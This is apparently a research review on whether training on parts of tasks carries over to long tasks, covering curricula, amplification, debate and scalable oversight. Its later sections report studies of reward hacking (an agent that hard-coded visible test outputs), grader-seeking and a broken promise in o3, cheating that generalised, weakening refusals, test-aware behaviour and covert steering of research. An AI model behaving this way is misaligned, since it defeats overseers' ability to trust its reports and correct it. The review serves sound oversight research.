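Models trained on solutions that handled two operations at a time could solve longer chains with an even number of operations, but were near chance on odd ones. They had practised every operation in pairs but couldn't do the single one left over. This is an exception to the finding that practice on combinations also teaches the parts. Reinforcement learning on chains of 9 to 15 operations then taught the models to solve much longer odd chains, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Their answers became longer when rewards began to rise, then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first split all the pairs into single steps, then went back to using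 pairs where they fitted.

The order of the steps also mattered. Models trained to work forwards or backwards along a chain could handle longer chains, but models trained to solve separate blocks and then join the results could not. Working in blocks requires a model to keep several results available at once, much as He and colleagues' segment trees do. All the test problems were chains, though, so the comparison may favour working in a single direction.

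### Why intermediate answers make a task learnable

Learning theory helps explain why a model can fail to learn a whole task from final answers but learn it easily from smaller pieces. The standard example is parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even.

Suppose a learner is given the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, and the answer is whether positions 1, 3, 6 and 7 contain an odd or even number of 1s. The learner doesn't know which positions matter. Those positions contain 1, 1, 0 and 1, which is three 1s, so the answer is "odd".

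Final answers alone give the learner almost no information about whether it is getting closer. If the learner correctly guesses positions 1, 3 and 6 but misses 7, its prediction is right only when position 7 contains a 0. On random inputs, that is half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one, and the learner cannot improve gradually. With eight bits, there are only 70 sets of four positions to try, but with 32 bits there are over 600 million sets of 16.

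Now suppose each training example also gives the parity of positions 1 and 3 (here even) and of positions 6 and 7 (here odd). The learner can identify each pair separately, because the correct pair's parity always matches its label, while any other pair's matches only half the time. Combining "even" and "odd" then gives "odd", the parity of all four positions.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a formal version of this idea in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. With intermediate answers, the number of updates a simple recurrent network needs to learn parity is polynomial in the input length, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Without intermediate answers, gradient descent on the full data needs exponentially many updates.

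The proof relies on every intermediate answer being a simple function of two earlier values. If s is the sum of two bits, then

2s² − 4s + 1

is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. An existing theorem guarantees that a sufficiently wide network can learn functions this simple efficiently. During training, the network receives the correct earlier answers, but in the test it has to use its own. As in He and colleagues' bound, its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates at the separate steps.

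The result extends to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The computation breaks down into simple logical operations, and a trainer could supply the result of each one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems are impossible to learn efficiently from final answers alone. In an experiment with 32-bit parity, a BERT-sized transformer learned nothing in over 2 million training steps without intermediate answers, but learned the task easily with them.

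This does not show that training on isolated parts is enough. A model could learn to compute the parity of two given bits without learning which positions to use. The intermediate answers provide that information, and they come from solutions to the full problem.

### Learning from problems of increasing size

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on easier problems can also make a hard task learnable, even if the model never writes its steps.

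The task alternates between information in the prompt and information the model has to remember. For example, a prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks when John plays. The model has to supply the fact that a quarterback plays football. In the mathematical version, each step rearranges N items twice, first in a hidden way and then in a way given in the prompt. A k-fold problem has k such steps.

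Training only on k-fold problems and their final answers requires an amount of data or computation that is at least N raised to a power proportional to k. This bound applies to "statistical query" learners, which use only averages over the data and are a common model of gradient descent. The proof constructs many possible sets of hidden rearrangements whose final answers agree hardly more often than chance, so averages barely distinguish the right set from the wrong ones, as with parity.

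The training required becomes polynomial if the model trains on one-step problems, then two-step problems, then four-step problems, doubling up to k steps. The first layer of the transformer learns the hidden rearrangements. Each later layer learns to join two stretches that the previous layer has worked out, so five layers are enough for 16 steps. The number of examples in the guarantee grows roughly as k⁴ × N⁶, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about 16.

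Training on a mixture of problem lengths from the start also works. An untrained layer only averages its inputs, which gives the layers above it nothing useful to learn from, so the lower layers learn first without a schedule. In one experiment, an ordinary transformer learned four-step problems when it trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems, but failed when it trained on four-step problems alone.

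Yao and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since a curriculum reduced the amount of data their models needed, but that amount still grew exponentially. The theorem covers a simplified transformer in which the researchers set some of the weights in advance. It also requires training problems of every size up to and including full length, because one-step problems alone would train only the first layer and not the layers that join steps together.

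### Cutting long calculations into short ones

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks how much intermediate information a learner needs if it can choose what to ask for. The paper studies semiautomata, systems that update their state by the same rule after each input. Computing the parity of the 1s in a string of bits is an example, because the state is "odd" or "even" and each 1 flips it. For 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, the state after four bits is "odd", and the remaining bits, 0 0 1 0, change it to "even".

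In Rajaraman and colleagues' first setting, the learner can ask for the correct state at any point, and each request counts equally. Labelling every step takes a number of requests at least proportional to T, the length of the calculation. Their method needs a number that grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

One way to write out the intermediate steps is to cut a long calculation into L equal pieces and ask only for the states at the cuts. Each piece is then a short problem with a known start and end. Errors add up across the pieces, so guaranteeing a failure rate below 25% with 100 pieces requires an error rate below 0.25% on each.

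Training a single model to such accuracy would use up the savings. The method instead uses boosting, which trains several weaker models, each focused on cases the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. This reduces errors without using up the savings. Splitting the calculation once reduces the number of requests to roughly the square root of T, and splitting the pieces repeatedly reduces it further.

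The second setting resembles reinforcement learning because the model can only propose a state and find out whether it is correct. If a checker tests the state after each short block, the model can keep each correct block instead of having to solve the whole problem in one attempt, much as Ren and colleagues' method kept each proved claim. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that training can use these checks so that the amount of training needed depends on how often the model solves short blocks, not on its tiny chance of solving the full problem. Motwani and colleagues' gains from training on gradually longer chains are consistent with this, although they rewarded their models only for final answers.

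The guarantee depends on the state containing everything that later steps need. That is true of a tree after each insertion, but a half-finished proof or program rarely comes with a complete summary of this kind, or with a checker that can test it at any point. The short problems are also pieces of real long ones, so they start from states that long calculations produce, whereas a separately written set of exercises might not. An outer loop passes each result to the next piece, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained on short problems would learn to pass the results along itself.

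## Whether people can supervise the parts and trust the whole

In most experiments so far, a program could check the final answer. No program can check a plan for a city's transport system or a summary of a long novel, and a person may lack the time or expertise to judge either. Researchers call the problem of giving reliable feedback on such work scalable oversight. Some proposals have people judge pieces of the work, while others have them judge easier examples and rely on the model to generalise.

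### Building up from questions a person can answer

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a model learns from answers that a person produces with the model's own help. Someone comparing two transport plans could ask copies of the model which costs less, which serves more people and what might go wrong, and then weigh the answers. The training proceeds in a cycle:

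1. The model starts by answering at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help.
2. The model learns to give those simple answers.
3. The person splits slightly harder questions into simple ones, passes them to copies of the model and combines the replies.
4. The model learns to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies. Nobody has to know the right answer to a full question, because the person's way of combining replies defines a good answer.

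Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, a fixed rule rearranges 64 items, and the model has to work out an item's position after up to 63 rearrangements. The program splits 20 rearrangements, for example, into two sets of 10 and starts the second set where the first left the item. It keeps splitting until it reaches a single rearrangement, which it can look up. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network.

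Models trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers to the full questions. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of those answers, while amplification called the program that splits questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

This shows that the cycle can work when questions split cleanly. The researchers chose the training questions so that every sub-question came up reasonably often, the kind of coverage He and colleagues' bound requires. They acknowledge that the experiments don't test whether people can split interesting real tasks. The finished model also answers in one step, perhaps by a different method, so it gives no sub-answers for a reviewer to inspect.

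The research organisation Ought explored whether people who each see only a small piece of a problem can solve it together. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks what a person could do in 15 minutes with 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 copies to call on. In Ought's experiments, participants worked on programming puzzles and judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

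### Summarising a book from its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried supervision by parts on a real task, summarising books, with human labellers. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task took.

A program cut each book into around 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. A GPT-3 model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took three levels above the passages. For context, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level.

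The model learned from example summaries that labellers wrote and from their comparisons between pairs of its own summaries. The labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, so the labellers could judge the model's work there without reading the book.

Training began with the opening passages of each book. It then added the first summary of summaries (with its passages, the "first subtree"), and finally used examples from the whole tree. Each summary was a separate task, so no reward passed from a finished book summary back to the summaries below it.

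The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote.

Training on the first subtree worked about as well as training on the full tree, so practice on subtrees of about a dozen passages and one join carried over to trees with 200 passages and several levels of joins. This was a favourable case, because every join is another summarising task and a program did all the splitting. Full-tree training also had problems. The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why, though they found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

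Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries from any of the separate tasks, possibly because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried over into higher-level ones. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, given only that passage, summarised this as a proposal of marriage. A higher-level summary that repeated the proposal would be faithful to its input, so a labeller following the instructions would have no reason to mark it down. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting labellers consult the original text might have reduced such errors.

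### Learning from easier problems

When people can't judge a hard task even in pieces, they may still be able to judge easier examples of it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

gap recovered = (score after easy training − score with no training) ÷ (score after hard training − score with no training)

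If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gap between 50% and 60%.

The experiments covered science, general knowledge and school mathematics, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and either about ten examples in a prompt or 160 for training. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, and could be the better choice when the hard data contained twice as many wrong labels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, US eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

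Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Their results therefore don't show that easy data can teach a model something new.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a checker on easy problems, on the theory that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used competition mathematics, with levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their checkers included process reward models, which predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Training with feedback on each step is called process supervision, and it is another way of supervising parts. To score a whole solution for a vote, they multiplied the scores of its steps, much as the product baseline multiplies success rates.

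The table shows what happened when they used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model that had already learned from easy solutions.

| Further training | Easy problems (%) | Hard problems (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Easy problems, rewards for final answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| All problems, with rewards from the step checker | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final score of 34.0% beat the previous best of 33.0%, which came from a model trained on problems of every level. But nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. The gain on hard problems was about three more solved, out of roughly 260 in the test. A different training method reached the same scores without using any hard problems.

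The checker was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. A 34B model reached 52.5% when the checker helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, while a plain majority vote over 256 attempts reached at most 46%. Sun, Yu and colleagues report that the checker's advantage in such votes was larger on harder problems.

### Why later studies disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. They then sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

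Transfer was strongest between neighbouring difficulty levels. It weakened as the gap grew, and training sometimes left a model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but poorly on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty and compared only two or three broad levels. People and models often find different problems hard. In one set of competition problems, the number of reasoning steps had almost no relation to difficulty for models (a correlation of −0.08).

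This matters less for oversight than it might seem, because oversight depends on which examples people can label reliably. Hase and colleagues also compare easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare each with no training. If a model scores 60% untrained, 60.8% after easy training and 61% after hard training, easy training has achieved 80% of the gain from hard training but raised the score by less than one point. Kordi and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't directly show how well checkers trained on easy problems would work.

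The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning problems helped with harder ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that GRPO generalised best overall.

Other reinforcement-learning results are less encouraging. In *POPE* (2026), adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but pass@32 then levelled off lower than it did with the hard problems alone. In *Chart-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, training on easy tasks slightly lowered scores on two benchmarks, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. The model soon got about 90% of the easy tasks right, so it had little left to learn from them.

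Some of the disagreement may also come from unreliable difficulty labels. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that researchers estimate difficulty from a limited number of attempts, so a problem can count as hard in one evaluation and not in the next. Performance on problems that earlier work had called unlearnable improved during training, but at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

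None of these studies tests work that people cannot judge at all, since the researchers needed correct answers to score the results. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer by comparing mathematics and code with open-ended requests. Training on open-ended requests with a learned reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but rewards from a program that checks answers soon stopped improving open-ended work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for step-by-step rewards comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that steps in open-ended work often have no answer to check.

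### Tasks that may not split

Some tasks may not split into useful pieces. A detail in a detective story may seem trivial until the last chapter, and an author can build resentment between two characters through hints too small for any chapter summary to mention. Wu and colleagues think this may be a basic limit of splitting tasks up, and that a model that learns how to split them would solve only some of the problems.

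Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from their joint answer and the process can continue. The copies can also work in sequence, each using what the last one found. This weakens the requirement but doesn't remove it. If every chapter summary leaves out the small hints, more rounds of combining summaries won't recover them.

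### Debating one claim at a time

A mistake may also be hidden among many pieces. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a disagreement small enough for a person to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic challenges a step that uses an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the working system uses a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

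In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. But this assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, has already arisen in experiments with debate.

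Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which one system, the prover, splits its answer into claims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose an argument depends on 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. A critic who had to name the false claim would be right only once in 100 tries. An estimator can instead give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover cannot point to a claim whose probability is clearly wrong, yet 100 claims that each have a 1% chance of being false are together too weak to support the conclusion.

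Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation. An honest prover also wins if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its claims. Several tests that each support the same program can form a stable argument. A long chain in which every step must hold may be unstable, and the protocol then rejects it even if it is correct. This errs on the side of caution, but it could exclude many of the long tasks people need help with.

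A proof that honesty can win also doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Pfau says developers would need evidence that training had reached the honest outcome.

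The experimental evidence on debate is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive results come from tests that denied the judge access to reference material, which makes the judge's task artificially hard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly avoids this objection by showing the judge the problem and the proposed answer. It also cites a comparison in which debate was the most successful of four kinds of oversight, though all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

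The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates that the choice of judge also matters. Experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Correct parts and a misleading whole

Checking every part is not enough if the parts fail together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Developers would combine many results to estimate the chance that the new system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

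In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the system is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper alone would double the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, so that nine of them add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. Each paper can be correct about its own evidence in both cases, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would not notice that they share an assumption.

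Agents could make this worse because copies of one model share training data and weaknesses, and can produce more research than people can compare. Training on human approval also leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Researchers in this field can't rely on later failures to correct their mistakes, as those in most sciences can, because such a failure might be the release of a dangerous system.

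Pfau describes how a model advising a research team could steer it away from one promising direction while giving a reasonable answer every time. He suggests designing a game that rewards a model for making its choices among good answers look random, so that it can't use those choices to steer people. This addresses the combined effect of many answers, but not whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests and making an honest effort throughout a long task.

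Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting a problem useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true in safety research. Their stronger objection is that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on one another. They suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more easily. A second agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

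They also propose experiments that researchers could run now. One would measure how much an oversight method helps non-experts with problems that only experts could otherwise judge. Another would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team try to find them with AI help. To study generalisation, researchers could train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise, then test the agents on completed research projects whose results they haven't seen.

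In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute asks how to reward good behaviour that people cannot judge efficiently, and how to keep the errors left after training from being related in ways that could defeat human intentions. It expects that AI will be able to automate some parts of alignment research but perhaps not others. It lists long-horizon generalisation (whether abilities carry over to much longer tasks) as one topic that could help show which parts AI can automate.

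## Whether safe behaviour on parts carries over to long tasks

Safety depends on a model's conduct as well as its skills. Conduct is what a model does when it could do otherwise, including whether it makes an honest effort, refuses harmful requests and stays within its permissions. For example, a model that can write a program that solves the problem may still submit one that only passes the tests.

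A model can behave safely on each part of a long task and still produce an unsafe result. Suppose a coding agent makes three changes to a website. The first records the full contents of every request to the server, to help with debugging. The second adds a sign-in page, which sends the user's password in a request. The third lets support staff read the records. A reviewer could reasonably approve each change on its own, but together they let support staff see users' passwords.

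Long tasks also give a model more chances to misbehave, and the small risks at each step add up as small errors do. But a wrong calculation usually spoils the final result, while an improper shortcut can make the result look better, so training that rewards only the result may reinforce such shortcuts even as it reduces calculation errors.

Few studies train a model to behave well on parts of tasks and then test it on full tasks alongside a comparable model that lacked that training. Most of the evidence is about how finished models behave on long tasks, or how behaviour carries over from some training tasks to others of similar size.

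### Programs that pass their tests one feature at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured whether coding agents build working software or just satisfy the tests they can see. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a program that reads JSON data, to 110,000 lines, for an operating-system kernel.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification states that the features have to work together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The measure is

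reward-hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. The gap exceeded by only one run in ten grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size. Size predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21), because some small programs have awkward interactions and some large ones divide neatly into modules.

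Despite its name, the gap can come from either gaming or plain failure. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features didn't work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits.

Exploits were rare, but one was extreme. An agent that had to write a C compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run selected the table because it did better on the visible tests.

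In the most common failure, agents wrote separate code for each database feature, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and it is closer to a composition gap than to cheating.

Another experiment helps to separate a lack of incentive from a lack of ability. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together when the tests required it. However, this task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the combinations were too hard.

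Stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, though their visible scores were about the same. None closed the gap completely. The improvement could come from more honest effort or from better engineering, and test scores don't show which.

Part of the gap can also come from requirements that the visible tests leave out. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, outside the benchmark. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a test suite of only valid programs.

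More time did not reliably help. In earlier work, the same researchers had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then used each piece in training a full model. After 10 steps of optimisation, the piece ran faster alone but did not speed up the full model's training in 26.4% of tasks. After 100 steps, that share had risen to 57.8%.

These experiments didn't train a model, so they show what happens when a developer selects software by testing its parts, but not what a model learns by practising them. Newer models may also cheat less. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward-hacking rates from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, the rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't compare short tasks with long ones.

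### Refusals in long sessions

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep refusing harmful requests when their context contains a lot of text. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts that involve simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task so that lack of ability would not be the limiting factor, and measured refusals with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text in the agent's context.

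Refusal rates on harmful tasks changed differently across the four models. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, though the paper gives its final rate as about 10% in one place and as half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused nearly as often as before. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the text approached its 128,000-token limit.

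These changes are hard to interpret as changes in safety, because the models also became worse at the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so confusion may explain some of its extra refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but by 200,000 tokens it scored zero on harmless tasks and probably could not have completed harmful ones. A fall in refusals would be more worrying if the model could still do the tasks.

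A small share of the refusals came after the agent had started the task, when it might have gathered information or taken some action. A late refusal usually does little harm in a chat, but an agent may not be able to undo what it has done.

Hadeliya and colleagues varied the amount of text but not the number of steps in the task, so their results don't show whether an agent would recognise a harmful project whose purpose becomes clear only gradually. There is also evidence that refusals learned in chat weakened when the same models worked as browser agents.

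### Habits that spread between training tasks

Reinforcement learning on many small tasks strengthens whatever successful attempts have in common, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads under natural selection. For a trait that an answer either shows or doesn't, it becomes

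change in the trait's frequency = average of (w × s) − average of s

Here s is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The averages are over the answers the model gives before the update. If 20% of answers agree with the user and an update makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average, the share rises to 22%. The trait becomes more common whether it caused the reward or only occurred alongside whatever did.

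To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. In runs where at least half of the suggestions were right, agreeing was a good way to earn rewards, and the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

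Some habits can carry over to more tasks than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in every environment. If a model trains equally on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that helps with one kind can earn rewards in only a thousandth of the training, whereas working out what the grader scores highly might earn rewards in all of it.

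*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it is rare at first. This complicates the advice to train on a broad set of parts. Variety may help a model's skills transfer, as supporters of the first view argue, but it may also teach the model to please graders.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

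Such examples don't show how strong the tendency is, so the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact alternative to loops in the Python language) and the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them

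If the two copies use comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer instead has a negative gap. Using two opposed copies helps rule out the possibility that a model uses comprehensions more just because it has read about them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero. Honesty showed a similar change in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept the promise in a late version than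 in an early one.

The measure also responded as expected in models with known habits. When researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks, the model's grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The o3 results come from a single training run and don't compare narrow with varied training, so they don't test the prediction about variety. But they suggest that a model which behaves well on short tasks because it expects to be graded may not behave as well on a long project when nobody checks most of the steps.

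The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to grading. Its refusals became unreliable only when the situation looked like a graded task.

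The essay contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it give dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. Narrow training in how to behave can therefore generalise much further than the skills did in most of the experiments on composed tasks, or it can stop at a boundary the developer did not choose.

### Goals learned one after another

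Training in stages helped Motwani and colleagues' model solve longer chains of problems, but it may also leave earlier goals in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 learned a second goal after their first. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first.

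The training did not specify how the agents should choose between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did.

After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and this held them back from learning new ones. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then black crosses would tend to value crosses strongly and learn little about black. Reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

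The agents were far simpler than language models, and their task, choosing between two objects, was not a longer task made from familiar parts. Still, the experiment gives a reason to check the order of training as well as its content. Two models that have practised the same parts may behave differently on the full task because one was trained on a particular goal first.

### Training good conduct directly

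OpenAI has come closer to a controlled test of whether good conduct transfers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations from fields including health, science and education to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction. They compared the resulting model on more than 50 benchmarks with a baseline that used the same amount of computation.

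OpenAI reports broad improvements that extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence that conduct can carry over to new subjects, but weaker evidence about long tasks, because a new subject can come up in a single short exchange. A direct test would keep the subject the same and vary only the number of steps the model has to combine.

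OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a different method, which uses midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning. Some models were trained on documents about AI systems that behave well, and others on documents about systems that behave badly. The documents about bad behaviour made a model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the two kinds of document produced no substantial difference. Training on descriptions of good behaviour may therefore be a poor substitute for training on good behaviour itself, though the comparison covers only one model.

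Measuring conduct is also harder than measuring a skill, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says a central research question is how well its tests predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and it is still extending them to longer interactions. In one of its studies, models that often reason about how people are testing or overseeing them heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only under observation would be expected to do the opposite. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

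## How to test for transfer from parts to wholes

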